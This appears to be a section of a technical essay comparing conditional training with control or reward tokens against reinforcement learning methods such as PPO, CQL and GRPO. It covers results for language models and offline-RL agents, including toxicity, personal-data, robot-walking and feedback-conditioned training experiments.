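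If the token model matched new texts in every row and the copy with the log reward did not, that would supply the evidence now missing for the predictor view. If both matched the approved texts, the choice between them would depend on whether anyone needs the recovered mixture, which only the token model can supply. If the token model matched after "good" but failed on the mixture, it would still predict approved text well, but users could not rely on it to separate what people write from what raters like. If its answers after "good" were less varied than the approved texts themselves, conditional training would have reduced variety in a way the training data doesn't account for, as its critics suspect.

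## What the methods gain and lose in performance

Few developers would accept much worse outputs in exchange for probabilities they can interpret, so the appeal of conditioning depends on how well it performs. Experimental results differ between language models and agents, and many experiments compare methods that differ in more than the loss function.

### Early language models

Korbak and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 on models that were small for the time. Their toxicity score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a sample is offensive. It was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Under conditional training and under filtering, the score was still falling when training ended. Filtering did better than conditional training on Python style, but no method beat conditional training on the other two tasks.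 Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but helped little on the other tasks, and the two weighted-regression methods improved the scores only slightly.

Since the same classifier labelled the data and judged the results, these scores can't reveal offensive text that the classifier misses.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the scores from the beginning. For personal data, the score counts the items a detector finds per character of text:

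| Part of training that used the scores | Items per character |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.0013 |
| The last half (1.66 billion tokens) | 0.0018 |
| The last tenth (about 300 million tokens) | 0.0023 |

The paper reports the last figure for 3.3 billion tokens of finetuning, which looks like a slip because its longest finetuning run used 1.66 billion. The best of the three models produced a name, address or similar item about once every 770 characters, and the worst about once every 435. The paper describes using the scores throughout as two to three times as effective as the short run, but these figures differ by a factor of only 1.8.

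Some of that gap may come from the switch itself, because adding control tokens to a model that has never seen them makes it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. That period is a third of the short run but only 6% of the longer run, which also fell behind.

The gains cost little on tests of language. One test, LAMBADA, asks a model for the last word of a passage, and conditional training slightly exceeded standard pretraining on it. Another, GLUE, is a set of classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model gets some further training on each task before the test. The average scores on eight tasks were:

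| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

For comparison, a network without any pretraining scored 53.4. The average scores for standard and conditional training differ by about as much as repeated runs do, so they show no clear loss. Conditional training may have caused a small loss on one task, MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The toxicity model's score there dropped from 77.9 to 76.2, while repeated runs varied by less than 0.3.

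The models trained for Python style fell further behind the standard model on HumanEval, which sets programming problems and checks the answers with tests. Filtering closed the gap when a model had 100 attempts per problem, but conditional training did not. Filtering and both weighted-regression methods matched or beat conditional training. Part of the reason may be that the labels rewarded tidy code whether or not it worked. The test format may also have hurt the conditioned model. Korbak and colleagues put "good" at the start of the prompt and then blocked both control tokens, so the model had to write its answer without the token that came before nearly every line in training.

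Conditional training also made models more resistant to hostile prompts on average, but its worst-case results were mixed. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditioned model. The conditioned model did worse on personal data, scoring 0.058 to the standard model's 0.036, and on Python style, scoring 0.71 to 0.41. The Python score includes the prompt, however, so a badly formatted prompt counts against the model. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data.

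Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on ordinary pretrained models, but left those runs out because the results were not competitive with supervised finetuning. Their experiments therefore support conditional training over other ways of learning from scored text, but don't show how it compares with well-tuned RLHF.

Google took up the idea in the same year, adding control tokens for toxicity to a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as a follow-up with good results.

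### Quark against PPO

Lu and colleagues did compare their method with reinforcement learning. They implemented the PPO baseline themselves, with a KL penalty, and started both methods from GPT-2 Large, which has about 774 million parameters. The toxicity rows give the share of test prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and the perplexities come from a larger GPT-2 model:

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
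|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuation found, prompts like those in training | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity on those prompts | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Toxic continuation found, story prompts | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Perplexity on story prompts | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 0% | 43% | 47% |

The two methods are close on prompts like those in training, with a difference in toxicity of about 90 out of 10,000 test prompts. Quark's advantage is clearer on story prompts, which neither method trained on.

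When people compared pairs of continuations on the first kind of prompt, they judged Quark's and PPO's less toxic equally often, 12% of the time each, although Lu and colleagues claim that people rated Quark less toxic than every baseline. On story prompts, Quark led by 15% to 8%. People also found Quark's text fluent and relevant more often. Lu and colleagues report that Quark needed fewer parameters and less training time than PPO.

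These results show that a reward token can compete with PPO on a small model. But Quark also has a KL penalty and collects new samples from the improving model, so the results don't show that log loss on fixed data can do the same. In the same experiments, CTRL, which had learned its control codes from existing text, turned only 19% of negative prompts positive. But CTRL had not trained on this sentiment classifier's scores, so the gap can't be attributed to Quark's new samples alone.

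### Agents trained on recorded episodes

Offline reinforcement learning allows a closer comparison, since conditioned agents and value-based agents can train on the same recordings. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compared the decision transformer with CQL and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions whatever return they earned. The decision transformer did substantially better than both when rewards were sparse and the data was poor. It needed more data than CQL to learn a competitive policy, but it was more robust. CQL did best when the data was poor and came from a highly random environment. Behaviour cloning and the decision transformer were preferable to CQL on long tasks or with human demonstrations. On Atari, training the decision transformer on five times as much data multiplied its average score by 2.5.

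Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did better on most of the standard datasets they tried. They compared two such methods, TD3+BC and IQL, with the decision transformer and RvS, a simple network conditioned on return. The gap was widest in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. The robot wandered in the recorded episodes, so a method had to piece together a good route from several of them. Nothing in these mazes moves at random, so luck can't explain the gap.

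The conditioned agents did well on a different task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The training data were 25 human demonstrations, good but not perfect. The value-based method TD3+BC was highly unstable with so little data, and the decision transformer also beat IQL, another value-based method. The value-based methods did better on a second dataset for the same task, which had 5,000 expert episodes.

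Conditioning also has no general theoretical advantage in how quickly it learns from data. In the bounds of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that error takes 16 times as many episodes. The best value-based algorithm they consider needs only 4 times as many, but no one can run it efficiently. A practical version needs 32 times as many. The researchers don't know whether these rates are the best possible. In long tasks, the rates matter less than coverage, the share of recorded episodes with the requested return, which can be tiny.

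A simpler method, filtered behaviour cloning, has weakened the case for decision transformers where rewards are sparse. It discards the worse episodes and imitates the rest. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) tested it in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* For three simulated walking robots, they moved all of each episode's reward to its last step and kept the best 10% of episodes. For a robot arm that lifts a cube or sorts objects, they kept only the successful episodes. They also trained a decision transformer on the filtered data.

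The walking scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from a half-trained agent, "replay" data from everything that agent recorded while learning, and "expert" data mix medium and expert episodes:

| Data | Plain imitation | CQL | Decision transformer | Filtered imitation | Decision transformer, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, medium | 53.9 | 43.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
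| Walking, replay | 14.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Walking, expert | 47.7 | 29.4 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| Walking, average | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Robot arm, success rate | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Filtered imitation beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine walking datasets, with a network half the size and about a third of the training time. But most of its average lead comes from one dataset, the replay data for a one-legged hopping robot. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to about 0.4, far less than the variation between runs. The two methods are therefore best treated as tied, which still counts against the decision transformer because it is more complicated.

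Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the return-to-go indicates little more than whether the episode was good or bad. Asking for a high return then amounts to imitating the good episodes, which filtered imitation does directly. The late reward may also explain CQL's low scores, since CQL has to pass the value of that single reward back through as many as 1,000 steps.

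CQL compares better when rewards come at every step. Omori and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which CQL beat the decision transformer on the original walking data. They also cite a hybrid, the Q-value Regularized Decision Transformer, which adds value estimates to sequence prediction. On the same benchmark, it outperforms both of the methods it combines, which suggests that the transformer architecture isn't the cause of the decision transformer's weaker results. But the hybrid no longer trains only to predict the recorded action, because the added term favours actions with a high estimated value.

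### Scores and critiques in the prompt

Researchers have since applied conditioning to larger language models, often combined with other training. The purest recent version, in Luo, Liu and colleagues' *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), replaces the score with a written critique. They object that a single number discards too much information, because a reviewer might give 0.8 both to a correct but long-winded answer and to a concise one with many typos.

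The feedback-conditional policy has two stages. In the first, an existing model answers a set of instructions, and a person or another model comments on each answer. Training then puts the comment before the instruction and applies ordinary log loss to the answer. The ideal result is again the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, with the comment in place of "good". At run time, the user writes the comment they want the answer to deserve, such as "correct, efficient and compact".

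Answers that deserve unmixed praise may be rare in the data. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct but slow, 38% are fast but wrong, and 2% are correct and fast. Only the last group provides direct examples of what full praise should produce. Luo and colleagues hope that the model can combine what it learned about "correct" from the first group with what it learned about "fast" from the second, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing even if none of its training images showed one. This may work, but it relies on generalisation. Their proof that log loss leads to the right distribution covers only comments that occur in the data.

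The second stage is another case of repeated conditioning. The model generates answers after a positive comment, receives new comments on those answers, and trains on them with log loss.

Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments the method matched or surpassed both RFT, which tunes a model on selected good samples, and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has the model try each task several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the group. If the result holds more widely, training with log loss can perform as well as reinforcement learning when the model generates fresh data. The result is much weaker evidence about fixed data, where conditioning most clearly keeps prediction separate from preference.

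Written feedback also has a weakness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained to respond to critiques may follow them even when they are wrong. The survey places methods on a range from single-number rewards, which preserve the least of the critique, to written feedback, which preserves the most.

*RC-GRPO* (2026) trains agents that call software tools over several turns, and it uses log loss only to prepare the model for GRPO. An episode gets a "high reward" token if it ends in the right state and includes the essential actions, and a "low reward" token otherwise. The model first learns to predict the recorded actions given the token. It is then trained with GRPO, using tokens drawn from a chosen distribution and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the first-stage model.

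GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, so mixing high and low tokens within a group could help. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time after the high token and 20% of the time after the low one. In a group of eight attempts, all eight earn the same reward 66% of the time if they all use the high token, but only about 0.1% of the time if four use each token.

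However, the second stage makes the tokens less accurate as descriptions. It rewards success whichever token came first, so training pushes the agent towards success even after "low reward". The KL penalty counteracts this, but the final probabilities no longer simply match the frequencies in the labelled episodes.

A prompt may contain numbers that look like a requested score even though the model was never trained as a predictor. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a user's priorities in front of the prompt, for example 0.7 for one quality and 0.3 for another. They use PPO to train the model to increase the sum of the rewards weighted by these numbers, with a penalty if the average rewards differ too much from the numbers themselves. If the average rewards in this example were 0.9 and 0.3, the mean squared gap would be 0.02, which would trigger the penalty if the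 tolerance were 0.01.

The comparison by He and colleagues includes Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that also adapts a single model at run time but trains it with a supervised loss. They report that their own method follows users' priorities more closely, offers better trade-offs between the rewards, and copes better with priorities that weren't in training. This is more direct evidence than most comparisons give of how much performance supervised training loses, though it comes from the designers of the winning method. They tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card, so the extra reinforcement learning needn't require much hardware.

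### Where the losses come from

The experiments suggest that conditioning loses performance for several reasons. Some of its supporters expect it to do worse because the network has the harder problem of learning what text looks like at every score. This is plausible, but learning about bad text is probably one of the smaller reasons. They also note that decision transformers still come fairly close to other methods.

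Filtering helps isolate the harm from modelling bad examples because it keeps the prediction loss but drops those examples. If modelling bad text used up capacity that good text needed, filtering should usually perform better. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, it did better on programming but not on the language tests. In Omori and colleagues' experiments with walking robots, the decision transformer scored 2.5 points higher with all the episodes than with the best tenth. On the robot arm, it scored slightly higher with the filtered episodes.

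Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain why either conditioning on return or filtering out poor episodes could perform better. Poor episodes still contain information about how the environment works, but a network that responds to every return has to represent a more complicated function. Filtering also leaves less varied data, so the comparison can't measure the effect of capacity alone. Still, a shortage of capacity should hurt small networks most, and these networks were small, yet none of the results shows a large loss from it. Any such loss does come from keeping prediction separate from preference, because the base distribution includes the bad text.

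The decision transformer failed in the mazes for a different reason: conditioning attaches one total return to a whole episode. Offline training can't explain the failure, because IQL learned from the same fixed recordings and could join parts of different episodes. A method can keep prediction separate from preference without conditioning on a return. The Trajectory Transformer, a relative of the decision transformer, plans with its learned model's predictions instead.

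A similar problem arises with text. Suppose one recorded proof has a mistake only in its first half, and another only in its second. If each proof gets a single label, both are "bad", and the label doesn't show which half to copy. Labelling smaller units, as Korbak and colleagues did with sentences, gives the model more information, provided a scorer can judge each step without seeing the outcome.

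Conditioning on success also barely changes the policy when good and bad choices have similar success rates. In the example with two slot-machine arms, it closed only 1% of the gap. This happens because the policy copies the conditioned distribution, which is only one way to use the predictions. If the model also forecasts the score, a user can instead generate several answers and pick the one with the highest implied approval. In the Australian example, that answer would always be "Canberra". This takes more computation and brings back the risk of exploiting the raters' mistakes, but it leaves the predictions unchanged.

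Luo and colleagues prove that if a task's checker perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the exact conditional distribution also maximises the success rate when the objective has no KL penalty.

A real network that can't tell which answer is correct still falls short when given a "correct" token, because the token doesn't give it that ability. A model trained with reinforcement learning has the same limit on a new problem, but it may have gained more ability from practice on earlier ones.

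A fixed collection of data can't provide that practice. Suppose a model solves hard problems once in 500 attempts, and the data contain four attempts at each of 1,000 problems. About 8 of the 4,000 attempts will be correct, which is very little to learn from. If training on them raised the success rate to 1 in 50, a second set of 4,000 attempts would contain about 80 correct ones. At 1 in 10, a third set would contain about 400. These rates are invented, but they show why a single round of conditioning can look much worse than reinforcement learning on hard problems even when both would benefit equally from the same examples.

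This disadvantage comes from training offline, and it affects any method confined to the original recordings, including CQL. Developers can reduce it and still train by log loss if they use new data generated by the model, as in the second stage of Luo and colleagues' method. But this weakens the separation in another way, because the new data show what the model writes instead of what people wrote. A developer who needs both the separation and the better performance can keep a copy of the original model for predictions and train the other on new data, but must then store and run two models.
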